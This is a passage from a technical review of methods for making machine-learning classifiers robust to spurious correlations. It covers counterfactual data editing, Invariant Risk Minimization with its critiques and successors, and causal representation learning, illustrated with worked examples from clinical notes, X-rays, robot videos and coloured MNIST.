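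A language model that imitates another caregiver can copy the link that the edit should remove. For example, if one caregiver mostly sees patients with high blood pressure and always records the reading, a model trained only on that caregiver's notes may treat the readings as a matter of style and add false ones to a healthy patient's note. Feder and colleagues therefore supply auxiliary data, such as medications, laboratory results and vital signs. They assume that among patients with the same auxiliary data, who wrote the note is unrelated to what any given caregiver would have written, and that every such group includes notes by each caregiver.

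Their method, CATO, has two versions. One prompts a language model to rewrite a text in the style of matched examples. The other, which they used for the main clinical results, edits the vector of numbers with which a network represents a note. It borrows from difference-in-differences, a method economists use to estimate the effect of a policy. To estimate patient i's discharge summary as caregiver c would have written it, the method finds a similar patient j who had the same caregiver at first and whose summary c did write. The change in j's notes is then added to i's earlier note:

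xᵢ(c) = xᵢ,earlier + (xⱼ − xⱼ,earlier)

If one entry of the vector went from 1 to 4 for patient j and started at 2 for patient i, the estimate for patient i is 2 + 3 = 5. This calculation treats the change as the effect of the new author, but a discharge summary also differs from an earlier note because of what happened to the patient in between. Matching on drugs and test results can only partly correct for that.

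The classifiers were trained on MIMIC-III, a database of notes from one Boston hospital, and tested on notes from other institutions. In finding medical conditions in the text, CATO raised precision by more than 7 points and recall by more than 8 over ordinary training, and it beat reweighting, an MMD penalty, IRM and group DRO. Another task was to find personal details left in notes after the obvious identifiers were removed. The table gives F1, which combines precision and recall, for that task, and accuracy on restaurant reviews, where the nuisance was whether the review mentioned the food.

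| Training data | Personal details, other hospitals (F1) | Restaurant reviews (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.9 | 64% |
| Original with weights | 70.0 | 68% |
| Original plus unguided rewrites | 66.5 | 62% |
| Original plus CATO's edits | 71.9 | 75% |

Unguided rewriting did slightly worse than no rewriting, so generated text alone does not explain the gain. But on personal details, CATO's lead over plain weights was under two points. Feder and colleagues had selected the restaurant reviews so that mentioning food had a 0.72 correlation with the rating. The classifier was a simple word-counting model. CATO also had 2,537 rewrites, while the unguided method had 1,000, so part of CATO's lead may come from having more rewrites.

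Food is also an awkward nuisance variable, because the editor can't make a review mention food without inventing an opinion of the meal, and that opinion is evidence about the rating. The method handles this by matching on the diner's actual food and overall ratings. The example prompt in the appendix asks GPT-4 to give the review the same score as the comparison review, but doesn't tell it to leave everything else unchanged. So whether the edited review still fits its label depends on how good the match is.

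Feder and colleagues also simulated bad edits that moved the nuisance only part of the way to its new value. Even when the edits moved it about a fifth of the way on average, editing beat the alternatives when the nuisance and the label were strongly linked. This is encouraging for editors that change too little, but it doesn't cover editors that damage the part of the text that carries the label.

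Cho, Zhang and colleagues measured that damage in *Expert-guided Clinical Text Augmentation via Query-Based Model Collaboration* (2025). They describe their version of CATO as a prompt to change only the physician's writing style, which is simpler than matching patients. Their tables give different figures, but the rewritten notes kept between 47% and 62% of the original medical terms and added new ones equal to between 62% and 77% of the original number. Many of the lost terms had been replaced by synonyms. When synonyms counted as the same concept, the notes kept 72% of concepts and gained 38%. The rewriting models had at most three billion parameters, so a current model would probably do better.

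Their remedy is a small medical model that lists the terms the editor must not change. Suppose the editor alters half of the important terms when it has no list. If a list catches 90% of those terms, and the editor alters 10% of the listed terms and still half of the others, the expected share of altered terms is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 14%. In their measurements, the list raised the share of terms kept to 79% and reduced the new concepts to 26%, but hardly changed the share of concepts kept (73%).

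The style prompt improved a BERT model's predictions of readmission, death and length of stay. With a Qwen model it improved only readmission predictions, from 52.6% to 55.2%, and that gain was smaller than the spread between runs. The test notes came from the same database as the training notes, so the results do not measure protection against a new hospital's style. They do show that a prompt to change only the style can produce edits that change much more.

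### Changing the scene in robot videos

Some edits are easier to make in images, because a program can recolour an object exactly, but replacing a background requires a generative model. *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses such models to edit training data for robot arms. The data are recordings of a person guiding the arms through a task, and the label is the movement at each moment. An image editor changes the background or lighting in the first frame according to a text prompt. A video generator then redraws the recording from all cameras in the new style, following the outlines of the original so that the movements still fit.

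They mixed real and edited recordings of a clothes-folding task in different proportions and measured the error in the predicted movements.

| Real : edited | Error in changed scenes | Error in original scenes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 : 0 | 0.0700 | 0.0021 |
| 100 : 100 | 0.0010 | 0.0036 |
| 100 : 200 | 0.0010 | 0.0034 |
| 100 : 300 | 0.0242 | 0.0037 |
| 100 : 400 | 0.0015 | 0.0037 |
| 100 : 500 | 0.0018 | 0.0048 |

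Tong and colleagues interpret the jump at 300 as a threshold beyond which synthetic data corrupt the training signal. But the error falls again at 400, and there is only one figure per mixture, so a single unstable training run would explain the jump just as well. The error in familiar scenes, in the last column, follows a steadier pattern and more than doubles as edited recordings come to dominate the mixture.

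The quality of the edits mattered. On a score that rewards accuracy in changed scenes and penalizes losses in the original ones, the paper's generator reached 60.3 at its best mixture. Two earlier video-editing methods reached 35.2 and 22.4, with the higher score going to the one that made more realistic videos, and simple background replacement reached 14.8. On a physical robot, a policy trained only on real recordings picked up a toy in 11 of 20 attempts in the familiar scene and in none of 20 against a new background. A policy trained on both real and edited recordings succeeded in 14 attempts in the familiar scene and 17 against the new background.

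Generators learn from photographs that contain the usual associations, so a generator may add a pond when asked to put a duck in a forest. If this happens in 40% of the edits that ask for an unusual background, the visible background in the set of 2,000 bird photographs still matches the bird in 68% of cases, down from 90% but above the intended 50%.

Visible traces of editing can do more harm. Suppose the editor leaves a faint halo around each bird. Photographs of water without a halo are originals, and 90% of them show waterbirds. Photographs of water with a halo were edited from photographs of land, and 90% of them show landbirds. A network that detects the halo can classify 90% of the training set from background and halo alone. In use, no photograph has a halo, so the network relies on the original shortcut. Tong and colleagues warn that artifacts can introduce new spurious correlations,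 and the risk is greatest when only the changed examples pass through the editor. CATO, for example, keeps the original text whenever the caregiver is already the right one. Sending every example through the editor, including those whose background stays the same, removes this clue, but the model then trains only on slightly unnatural pictures.

### When the shortcut never fails in training

Unlike weighting, editing can create a combination that the data lack, such as a waterbird over land. Xu, Zeng and Paisley (2026), in *Intervention, Not Shared Latents*, studied how much this matters for systems that generate sound from video. In their causal graph, an event, such as a cup hitting the floor, causes both the picture and the sound, while the objects' appearance affects only the picture. If one material always accompanies one event, a model can choose the sound based on the material.

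Their simplest experiment has eight events and eight appearances, and the event affects the video less than the appearance does. With probability ρ, the appearance is the one paired with the event, and otherwise it is random. The next table gives the error in the predicted sound on videos where appearance and event are unrelated, after different amounts of training. A model that does not use the shortcut has an error of about 0.001.

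| Training steps | ρ = 0.80 | ρ = 0.95 | ρ = 0.99 | ρ = 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.0033 | 0.0099 | 0.0519 | 0.1046 |
| 1,500 | 0.0018 | 0.0028 | 0.0216 | 0.1131 |
| 6,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0012 | 0.0015 | 0.1320 |

More training removes the shortcut at every value below 1, but makes it worse at exactly 1. When the appearance always matches the event, a model that follows the appearance has the same training error as one that follows the event, so the training data can't distinguish them. At 0.99, a batch of 256 examples contains about two mismatches on average, which is enough to penalize the shortcut if training is long enough.

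This result is better than most real datasets would allow. Xu and colleagues generated their training batches from the model, so the network kept receiving new mismatches. A real dataset has a fixed number of mismatches, and a large network can memorize them, as happened with Waterbirds in the previous section. A dataset that looks well mixed can also contain perfect links. When Xu and colleagues tied appearance to event for only half of the events, the error was 0.0488 for those events and 0.0012 for the rest.

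At ρ = 1, adding edited videos with the correct sound reduced the error from 0.183 to 0.0012. Xu and colleagues had proposed enforcing counterfactual invariance directly, by penalising any change in the prediction between a video and its edited copy. They acknowledge that this penalty did no better (0.0011), but it needs no label for the edited pair, so it can use unlabelled video. With labels for only 2% of the examples, its error was 0.0036, compared with 0.0055 for training on the edited copies.

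The shortcut also has to be easier to learn than the real signal. Making the event more visible cut the ordinary model's error under random appearance from 0.263 to 0.0027, even though the shortcut was still perfectly linked to the label in training. Edits are therefore most valuable where the real signal is subtle, which is also where an editor is most likely to damage that signal.

A test of MMAudio, an existing model that adds sound to silent video, was less conclusive. Xu and colleagues found that turning 24 real videos grey changed the category of the sound in 62% of cases, although colour should not matter. Random noise of the same strength changed it in 60%, so the model may be sensitive to any disturbance and not to colour in particular. The researchers then trained the model to produce the same output when a video was recoloured. On a separate set of videos, the effect of turning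 them grey fell from 70.8% to 54.2%, but rotating the colours had as much effect as before. The effect of playing the videos backwards, which can legitimately change the sound, also fell, from 58.3% to 43.1%, so the training had made the model less responsive to its input in general.

### Shortcuts that nobody edits

Someone still has to choose Z, and the choice has to include every nuisance if each one identifies the event perfectly. Xu and colleagues gave their simulated videos three nuisances. When each identified the event perfectly, editing one or two did not help, because the model relied on whichever remained. The error was 0.160 with no edits, 0.171 with one nuisance edited, 0.201 with two and 0.0001 with all three. When each nuisance identified the event only 80% of the time, the corresponding errors were 0.0040, 0.0005, 0.0002 and 0.0001, so every additional edit helped.

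## Learning invariance from several environments instead of a graph

Weights, penalties and edits all require someone to name the nuisance variable. Often nobody can, because the people who took the pictures never noticed what made theirs different. But they usually recorded where each picture came from, and a shortcut's strength tends to vary between sources. In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues proposed comparing these sources, or environments, to find stable features.

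One example is a classifier that tells cows from camels. In one country 80% of the cows stand on green pasture, and in another 90% do. The link between cows and grass is strong in both countries but not constant, so a classifier that has to work elsewhere should not use it. Researchers normally pool and shuffle their photographs before training, which hides the difference between the countries.

An earlier technique, invariant causal prediction, searches a table for the columns whose relation to the label is the same in every environment. It assumes a meaningful causal graph over the observed variables, which Arjovsky and colleagues call awkward for pixels. An image has hundreds of thousands of correlated pixels, and the causal relations hold between the things in front of the camera. The search time also grows exponentially with the number of variables. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore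 wanted a method that learns the relevant features from the image. They argue that a developer usually needs only the relations that do not change, rather than the whole graph.

### One classifier for every environment

IRM treats a network as a representation φ followed by a classifier w. Let Rₑ(w ∘ φ) be the average error of the two together in environment e. The objective is to

minimize Σₑ Rₑ(w ∘ φ)

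subject to the condition that, in every training environment, no other classifier on top of φ has a lower error than w.

In the paper's example, X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂. X₁ has variance σ², Y is X₁ plus noise of variance σ², and X₂ is Y plus noise of variance 1. σ² is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. A regression on both columns gives X₁ and X₂ weights of 0.09 and 0.91 in the first environment, and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. Since the best weights differ, the condition rules out using both columns. A regression on X₁ alone has a weight of 1 in both environments, so IRM keeps X₁, although X₂ predicts Y far more accurately in the training data. If something later fixed X₂ at a million, the regression on both columns would fail badly and the one on X₁ would be unaffected.

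The objective has two levels, because checking the condition for a single φ means finding the best classifier in each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a penalty they call IRMv1. They let φ output the prediction itself, fix the classifier as multiplication by w = 1, and minimize

Σₑ [ Rₑ(φ) + λ · ( slope of Rₑ(w · φ) with respect to w, at w = 1 )² ]

The slope shows whether scaling all the network's outputs up or down would reduce the error in environment e. If the slope is zero in every environment, no rescaling would reduce the error in any of them. The weight λ sets how much a nonzero slope counts relative to ordinary accuracy.

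Their main test was coloured MNIST, the digits from an earlier section. They labelled digits 0 to 4 as 0 and digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped a random quarter of the labels. Colour matches the resulting label in 80% of the images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test environment, so it is a better guide than shape in training and a very bad one in the test.

| Model | Training environments | Test environment |
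|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (ERM) | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

IRM came close to the grey-image model even though nobody had specified that colour was the problem. But Kamath, Tangella and colleagues point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) that the original team chose IRM's settings using accuracy in the test environment as well as the training environments, and chose ERM's arbitrarily. IRM's 66.9% accuracy shows that a good setting exists, but a developer without test data would still have to find it.

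### The causal assumption inside the condition

For the usual losses, the best classifier outputs the average label among cases with the same φ(X). One classifier can be the best in every environment only if that average is the same in all of them. With a yes-or-no label, this means Y must be independent of the environment E given φ(X).

Whether good features satisfy this condition depends on the causal graph. The condition holds if the features cause the label and the environment affects only the features, because knowing φ(X) blocks the path E → φ(X) → Y. It fails if the label causes the features and the environment affects how common the label is, because the arrow E → Y remains open whatever φ(X) is.

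Suppose a shadow appears in 80% of X-rays from patients with a disease and 20% of the others, at every hospital. This feature is as stable as anyone could wish. At a hospital where half the patients are ill, the probability that a patient with the shadow is ill is

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

At a hospital where 10% are ill, it is

0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 0.31

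The best classifier predicts "ill" at the first hospital and "healthy" at the second, so the shadow breaks the IRM condition. Ignoring the shadow also fails, because the best constant prediction is 0.5 at one hospital and 0.1 at the other, so no representation of this feature satisfies the condition. The difference between the hospitals would be even larger with the pneumonia rates in Zech and colleagues' data, where the same shadow would mean a 68% chance of pneumonia at Mount Sinai and 5% at the NIH.

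IRM can also keep an unstable feature. For example, a mark might appear on 95% of the ill patients' X-rays and 5% of the others at the first hospital, but on 53% and 0.3% at the second. The mark's frequency in each group differs greatly between the hospitals, yet at both, a patient with the mark has a 95% chance of being ill and a patient without it has a 5% chance, so IRM would keep it. The data would be the same whether the mark is a cause of the disease that happens to be rarer at the second hospital, in which case keeping it is right, or a by-product of how the two hospitals treat their patients, in which case keeping it is wrong.

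Arjovsky and colleagues explicitly assume that the average label, given its direct causes, is the same in every environment. The environments may differ in any other way. In a dialogue at the end of the paper, one of two fictional students argues that most image classification is causal, because people write the labels after looking at the pictures. The other replies that an X-ray labelled with the result of a biopsy may be anticausal.

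Even coloured MNIST can be read as either the digit causing the label or the label causing the digit, because its two labels are equally common. If someone made the label 1 rarer in one environment by showing fewer high digits, a high digit would still have the label 1 three quarters of the time, and IRM's condition would still hold. If they instead deleted images labelled 1 at random, a high digit would have that label less often, and the condition would fail. Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, report that changing the share of each label between environments makes IRM fail on a simplified version of the task.

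They also fix the anticausal case by weighting each example by P₀(Y) / Pₑ(Y), where P₀ is a reference label distribution shared by all environments. If P₀ gives ill and healthy patients equal shares, ill patients at the second hospital get a weight of 5 and healthy ones 0.56, and the probability of illness given the shadow returns to 0.8. This reweighting replaces one causal assumption with another, but according to Wang and Veitch, people who use IRM often do it without documenting it, as if it were a harmless optimization trick. The resulting classifier also needs its base rate corrected before use.

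### How many environments are enough

With only a few environments, a combination of shortcuts can look stable even when each shortcut varies. Suppose colour and lighting both predict the label, with the same amount of noise. In environment A, colour averages 1 for positive cases and −1 for negative ones, and lighting averages 0.5 and −0.5. In environment B the two are swapped. The best weight for either shortcut alone differs between A and B, but their sum averages 1.5 and −1.5 in both, so it meets IRM's criterion. In a new environment where both shortcuts reverse, the sum predicts the wrong label. Training on a third environment could have shown that the sum isn't stable.

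Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) prove the general version in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*. In their model, a label with a fixed base rate generates stable features and dₑ environmental features, which vary between environments, and the image is a function of all these features. When that function is linear, IRM recovers the right predictor, which uses only the stable features, if there are more than dₑ training environments, apart from degenerate cases. If there are dₑ or fewer, and their average environmental features are linearly independent, some predictor that uses environmental features satisfies IRM's invariance condition and has a lower error than the right one, so IRM prefers it. If the environmental features are informative enough, IRM can even prefer a predictor that uses only those features.

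Arjovsky and colleagues also had a linear guarantee, but it required more environments as the representation grew. They called this pessimistic because two environments were enough in their experiments. However, Coloured MNIST has only one shortcut, so its two training environments put it just above Rosenfeld and colleagues' threshold. X-rays that vary in text, orientation and colouring would need at least four hospitals even in the linear case, and nobody knows how many ways X-rays actually vary.

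The result is worse for nonlinear functions. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a representation that uses only stable features near the training data and all features elsewhere. Its penalty is almost zero, and it differs from the right predictor on a share of training cases that shrinks exponentially with dₑ. In a sufficiently different environment it behaves like ERM, and if the shortcuts reverse there, it is wrong on nearly every case. This proves that the two can score almost the same on the objective, but not that training a network would find the bad one. Kamath and colleagues note that the construction relies on environments that barely overlap, so that a representation can memorize which region belongs to which environment. They cite *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020), which argues that IRM can beat ERM only when the environments overlap substantially.

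Kamath and colleagues also have a more hopeful result for cases where inputs and labels take finitely many values and the probability of each combination is an analytic function of some underlying parameters, meaning that its values in one region determine its values everywhere. In these cases, almost any two environments are enough to determine which predictors are invariant across all environments. The result assumes the exact objective, unrestricted classifiers and unlimited data.

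Environments must also differ in a useful way. Two random halves of one dataset have the same distribution, so comparing them doesn't help identify invariant features, and splitting by an arbitrary variable can create new associations, as Arjovsky and colleagues warn. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) describes a test of the original IRM code on digits with two labels and two colours per label. In one version, the two colours of each label appeared in a 60:40 ratio in one environment and 40:60 in the other. IRM did no better than ERM, while a model trained on grey images worked perfectly. If no colour was shared between labels, the invariance condition predicts this result, because colour then identified the label without error in both environments and counted as invariant.

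### What the penalty lets through

IRMv1 enforces a weaker condition than the objective it approximates. Kamath and colleagues show the difference with an example in which each input has a digit and a colour, and each label is +1 or −1. The digit predicts the label correctly 90% of the time in every environment. The colour predicts it correctly 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments and 10% of the time in the test environment.

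The exact objective leads to a predictor that uses only the digit and outputs 0.8 or −0.8, the average label given the digit. The version with a rescaling classifier, which IRMv1 approaches as λ grows, outputs 0.96 when digit and colour both indicate +1, and 0.29 when the digit indicates +1 and the colour −1. The true average labels in the two environments are 0.95 and 0.93 in the first case, and 0.38 and 0.50 in the second. The predictor is therefore too confident when the cues agree and too cautious when they disagree. These errors cancel, so rescaling all outputs by the same factor would not reduce the loss.

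Adding more environments of this kind does not remove the bad predictor. The zero-slope requirement is linear in the share of mismatched colours, so a predictor that satisfies it at two values satisfies it at all values. In the test environment, where always answering 0 gives an error of 0.5, the exact predictor had an error of 0.18, ERM 0.28 and the rescaling version 0.38. All three follow the digit and make the same yes-or-no guesses, so they have the same accuracy and differ only in confidence. When Kamath and colleagues trained networks on a coloured MNIST version of this problem, IRMv1 and ERM did about equally badly.

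Small samples are also a problem. Kamath and colleagues took three environments in which the rescaling version works and changed each probability by at most half a percentage point, as sampling error might. The only predictor that still satisfied the method's constraint was the one that always outputs 0. A moderate λ makes the method tolerant of such noise, but they know of no principled way to choose it.

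They also show that the exact objective can select a poor predictor. When two predictors are both truly invariant, IRM picks the one with the lower training error, even if it does worse in unseen environments.

### Ordinary training as a competitor

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine methods on equal terms. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had both worked on IRM, used seven image datasets, each divided into domains such as photographs, cartoons and sketches, and held out one domain at a time for testing. They tried 20 random hyperparameter settings per method for each held-out domain and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. They gave every method a fairly large network, and they applied strong random changes to the training images in all datasets except the digits.

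How they chose among the 20 settings mattered a great deal. One way was to use held-out images from the training domains. Another was to use images from the hidden domain, but they do not consider this a valid benchmark because a developer would not have those images. The table gives average accuracy in the hidden domains for ERM, IRM and two methods that match the representation's distribution across domains.

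| Method | Coloured MNIST, chosen on training domains | Coloured MNIST, chosen on hidden domain | All seven datasets, training domains | All seven datasets, hidden domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 52.0% | 58.5% | 67.0% | 68.9% |
| IRM | 51.8% | 70.2% | 66.0% | 69.2% |
| Matching overall | 51.5% | 58.3% | 66.4% | 68.2% |
| Matching within each label | 51.9% | 62.0% | 66.1% | 68.7% |

No method beat ERM's average by more than one point, however models were selected. On coloured MNIST, IRM led ERM by almost 12 points when selection used the hidden domain, but this lead disappeared when selection used only the training domains. Networks that rely on colour do better on held-out images from the training domains, so selecting on those images favours them. The coloured MNIST figures are averages over hiding each of the three domains in turn and are not comparable with the 66.9% above. On the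 other six datasets, IRM was nearly two points behind ERM even when selection used the hidden domain.

This is strong evidence that a developer with ordinary photographs from several sources should first train a good ERM model, but weaker evidence about the theory. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that in every dataset except coloured MNIST, the domain changes what the images look like but probably not how they relate to the label. If the nuisance has no link to the label in training, IRM has no shortcut to remove. They also ask whether anyone should expect a network trained on photographs to classify cartoons, and suggest medical images from different hospitals as a more realistic test.

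### Replies and successors

Defenders of IRM have mostly specified when it applies. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* compares ERM and IRM on versions of coloured MNIST with different causal structures. When the distribution of inputs shifts but P(Y | X) stays the same, the theory gives neither method a clear advantage. When the colour is an effect of the label, or shares a hidden cause with it, ERM stays biased however much data it has, and IRM can do better.

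Others changed the objective. One popular variant penalizes differences in error between environments, but Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their negative results to it and to several similar proposals. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) and *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) reused the original coloured MNIST environments, which have balanced labels and a single shortcut. Their scores are therefore easy to compare with IRM's, but these environments leave out the label shift and multiple shortcuts that cause the failures above.

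*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) proposes MRI, which keeps the average prediction for each label constant across environments, whereas IRM keeps the average label for each prediction constant. The shadow on the X-ray satisfies MRI's condition at both hospitals. In one version of coloured MNIST, IRMv1 had a test loss of 0.69, the same as answering "50%" every time. MRI did only slightly better, at 0.64 to 0.66 depending on the optimizer. ERM's loss was 1.44, and that of a reference model with the right features was 0.58. In a version with less noise, MRI's loss was 0.29, compared with 0.47 for the best IRMv1 run and 0.24 for the reference model.

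### Which condition fits which graph

Wang and Veitch explain why these methods contradict one another. They start with a model that screened retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease and performed differently across 11 clinics in Thailand. The clinics varied in room lighting, camera wear and the use of eye drops. These factors affect the photograph but not the disease, and nobody recorded them. A hidden cause can still link them to the disease, for instance if staff leave the light on more often for patients with poor sight, and the strength of that link varies by clinic.

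If environments differ only in the distribution of this hidden cause, the causal graph must belong to one of three families. For each family, Wang and Veitch prove which condition every counterfactually invariant representation must satisfy.

| Causal structure | Example | Condition on φ(X) |
|---|---|---|
| The label causes the input | Disease and retina photograph | Independent of E given Y |
| The input causes the label, and a hidden cause links label and nuisance | Review text and helpfulness vote | Independent of E |
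| The input contains both causes and effects of the label | Disease and a large set of medical tests | Y independent of E given φ(X) |

These resemble Veitch and colleagues' conditions, but the environment takes the place of the nuisance, so nobody has to observe the nuisance. Only the third corresponds to IRM, which enforces a slightly weaker form of it. In the anticausal case, IRM needs the label weights described above. For the review votes, even a perfectly invariant representation may not support a single classifier that works in every environment, because the hidden cause can change how the text relates to the votes. Enforcing the wrong condition can make a model depend more on the nuisance than before.

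For the anticausal case, Wang and Veitch also guarantee that an invariant predictor's error in a new environment equals its old error, with each label reweighted by how much more or less common it has become. They expect label frequencies to change little in practice, but the changes are not small in the pneumonia data. Edits that change only the nuisance and cover all its values suit all three graphs, though Wang and Veitch acknowledge that nobody can produce a complete set of such edits for an unknown nuisance.

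Wang and Veitch suggest that researchers often apply invariance methods without regard to the graph, and that many benchmark tasks are anticausal, where matching within each label should work best. They cite other researchers' experiments in which this worked better than matching overall. In Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's benchmark, however, it did about as well as matching overall and slightly worse than ERM. Choosing the right condition seems not to help much when the shift is not the kind the theory describes, and Wang and Veitch leave open how often real shifts are of that kind.

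Work from 2025 and 2026 follows this line and no longer looks for one condition that suits every problem. SaCRL, Behnam and Wang's 2026 method, chooses among the three conditions in the table during training. In a 2025 study by Reddy and colleagues, IRM learned a relation with the wrong sign. None of the three graphs covers that case, because its hidden cause affects the useful inputs as well as the nuisance. Kostin and colleagues' 2026 result on choosing between predictors with a few labelled cases from the new environment could also help in choosing settings, but Arjovsky and colleagues designed IRM for people who cannot collect such cases.

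### Environments or a graph with labels

Veitch and colleagues' penalties work with data from one source, but the developer must name the nuisance, record its value for every example and know which way causation runs. IRM and its relatives replace the nuisance labels with the source of each example, which is often available without extra labeling. However, the sources must differ in every shortcut that matters and overlap enough to compare, and the developer must still know part of the causal graph, namely whether the label causes the input and whether the label's base rate changes between sources.

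A developer might have X-rays from three hospitals with pneumonia labels from laboratory tests, which makes the anticausal graph reasonable. If pneumonia rates differ between the hospitals, the developer should match within each label rather than use IRM without label weights. With only three hospitals, though, matching may leave a combination of scanner, text and orientation that happens to look stable in all of them. If a program can read the orientation from the image files, the developer can use it for a weight or a penalty, and then knows which shortcut the training targeted. No file records camera wear, so comparing hospitals may be the only way to find that shortcut.

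## Recovering the hidden variables from raw data

Comparing clinics may protect a classifier from camera wear, but it does not show how camera wear changes a photograph. Causal representation learning is a more ambitious approach that tries to find this out. It trains an encoder, a network that turns each photograph into values for the variables in a causal graph. If one output measured damage to the retina and another measured camera wear, a developer could put both in a table and apply graph surgery without changing the method.

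Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, write the problem as

X = G(H₁, …, Hₙ)

where X is the image, the H's are the hidden causal variables and G is an unknown nonlinear function. They propose a network with three parts. The encoder compresses the image into n noise terms, one for each hidden variable, which stand for everything that influences the variable apart from its direct causes. The middle part computes the hidden variables from the noise terms, following the arrows of the graph, and a decoder redraws the image. Training rewards accurate redrawing. Someone who knows the graph can build its arrows into the middle part, and this is where a hand-drawn graph would enter.

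A network can redraw images accurately without having found the right variables. Schölkopf and colleagues note that when all the images come from one distribution, infinitely many solutions fit them equally well.

### Why images alone are not enough

Suppose that images differ only in the shape A and the colour B of an object, and that A and B are independent standard Gaussians (mean 0, variance 1). Now define two other variables:

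U = (A + B)/√2 and V = (A − B)/√2

U and V each have mean 0 and variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Because they are jointly Gaussian, zero covariance makes them independent, so they have the same distribution as A and B. A decoder that receives U and V can compute the shape, (U + V)/√2, and the colour, (U − V)/√2, and draw the same picture. Both descriptions therefore produce the same images with the same probabilities, so more images would not help to choose between them. U and V are A and B with the axes turned by 45 degrees and one of them flipped, and any other angle would work as well.

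This defeats surgery. A person may correctly specify that hospitals affect colour but not shape, but the graph does not identify which encoder output is colour. If the developer treats U as shape, and a new hospital's scanner raises B by 2 in every image, the supposedly stable U rises by 1.41.

In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove that the problem is general. For any two or more independent hidden variables whose joint distribution has a density, infinitely many invertible transformations leave that distribution unchanged but make every new variable depend on every old one almost everywhere. If the variables are not Gaussian, one can convert each to a Gaussian by matching percentiles, rotate the Gaussians, and convert back. The theorem covers only independent hidden variables, though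 they expect a similar result for dependent ones.

Labels identify the shape axis only when there is no shortcut. If the label depends on shape and has no link to colour, images with different labels differ on average only in shape, which reveals the shape axis. But if the two groups of images differ by 1 in average shape and by 3 in average colour, the direction that best separates them is mostly colour. Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026) make the same point about large pretrained models in *Position*, arguing that observational data alone cannot, in general, distinguish a spurious dependency from a stable one, whatever the type of model.

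The theorem leaves open whether real images have enough structure for a well-designed network to find the right variables anyway. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of simple images, such as drawn shapes and photographs of toys. Each model compressed an image into ten numbers and reconstructed the image from them, and a penalty during training pushed the numbers towards independence. The researchers compared six versions of this method, each with six penalty strengths and 50 random starting points.

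The starting point and the penalty strength affected how well the models separated the hidden variables more than the choice of method did. Some models separated them well, but the researchers could not identify those models without knowing the variables' true values, even when they reused settings that had worked on another dataset. They also found no evidence that better separation reduced the number of labelled examples needed for later tasks. The journal version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that different measures of separation do not always agree.

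Statistical independence is a doubtful target in any case. Schölkopf and colleagues observe that forks and knives tend to appear together, yet a useful model would represent them separately. A disease and the scanner of the hospital that treats it also tend to appear together in the data, and that association is the reason for wanting to separate them.

### Changing one hidden variable at a time

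The tie breaks if the data also include images made after someone intervened on a hidden variable. The distribution of the hidden variables is a product of mechanisms, and an intervention on Hᵢ replaces only one factor. Let p be the density of the ordinary images and p′ the density after the intervention. Then

log p′(x) − log p(x) = log p′(hᵢ) − log p(hᵢ | direct causes of Hᵢ)

The function G affects both densities in the same way, so its contribution cancels, and the difference between the two sets of images depends only on the altered variable and its direct causes. If someone randomizes colour in the example above with a wider spread than before, the difference varies with B but not A, so a rotated axis no longer fits.

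*Score-based Causal Representation Learning* (2024) bases its method on the slopes of these log densities, which statisticians call scores. Its theorems distinguish hard interventions from soft ones. A hard intervention cuts every arrow into the variable, as the coin toss does in the aspirin example. A soft intervention changes the variable's mechanism but may keep the arrows, as when a hospital adopts a new prescribing policy.

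| Map from hidden variables to data | Data required | What the method recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | One hard intervention on each hidden variable | The graph, and every variable up to order and scale |
| Linear | One soft intervention on each hidden variable | Which variables are upstream of which, and every variable mixed with its ancestors |
| General, but invertible | Ordinary data and two different hard interventions on each hidden variable | The graph, and every variable up to order and an invertible rescaling |

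The second row is the closest to real data, since hospitals differ in their policies and seldom assign treatments at random, but its guarantee is too weak for the surgery formula. If aspirin use were a hidden variable in the lung cancer example, soft interventions might recover a mixture of aspirin and smoking, because smoking causes aspirin use. The relationship between that mixture and chest pain depends on which smokers get aspirin, so the surgery formula would again contain the prescribing policy.

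*Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (2022) uses interventions that set a hidden variable to a fixed value. Across a set of images that all have the colour B = 0, the encoder must keep one output constant. In the linear example, if the output aA + bB stays constant while the shape A varies, then a must be 0, so this output depends only on colour. The main result extends this to polynomial G, with one such intervention per hidden variable.

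Recovering the variables with more flexible functions takes more data. For example, the output B + A·B is 0 in every image with B = 0, but it mixes shape and colour in all other images. The paper's extension beyond polynomials therefore fixes each variable at many different values. With enough values, the recovered variable changes with the other hidden variables by no more than a chosen small amount. This requires that fixing one variable does not restrict the values the others can take. If a factory paints only its square parts red, photographs of red parts would fail this condition.

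### Several environments, or two views of one scene

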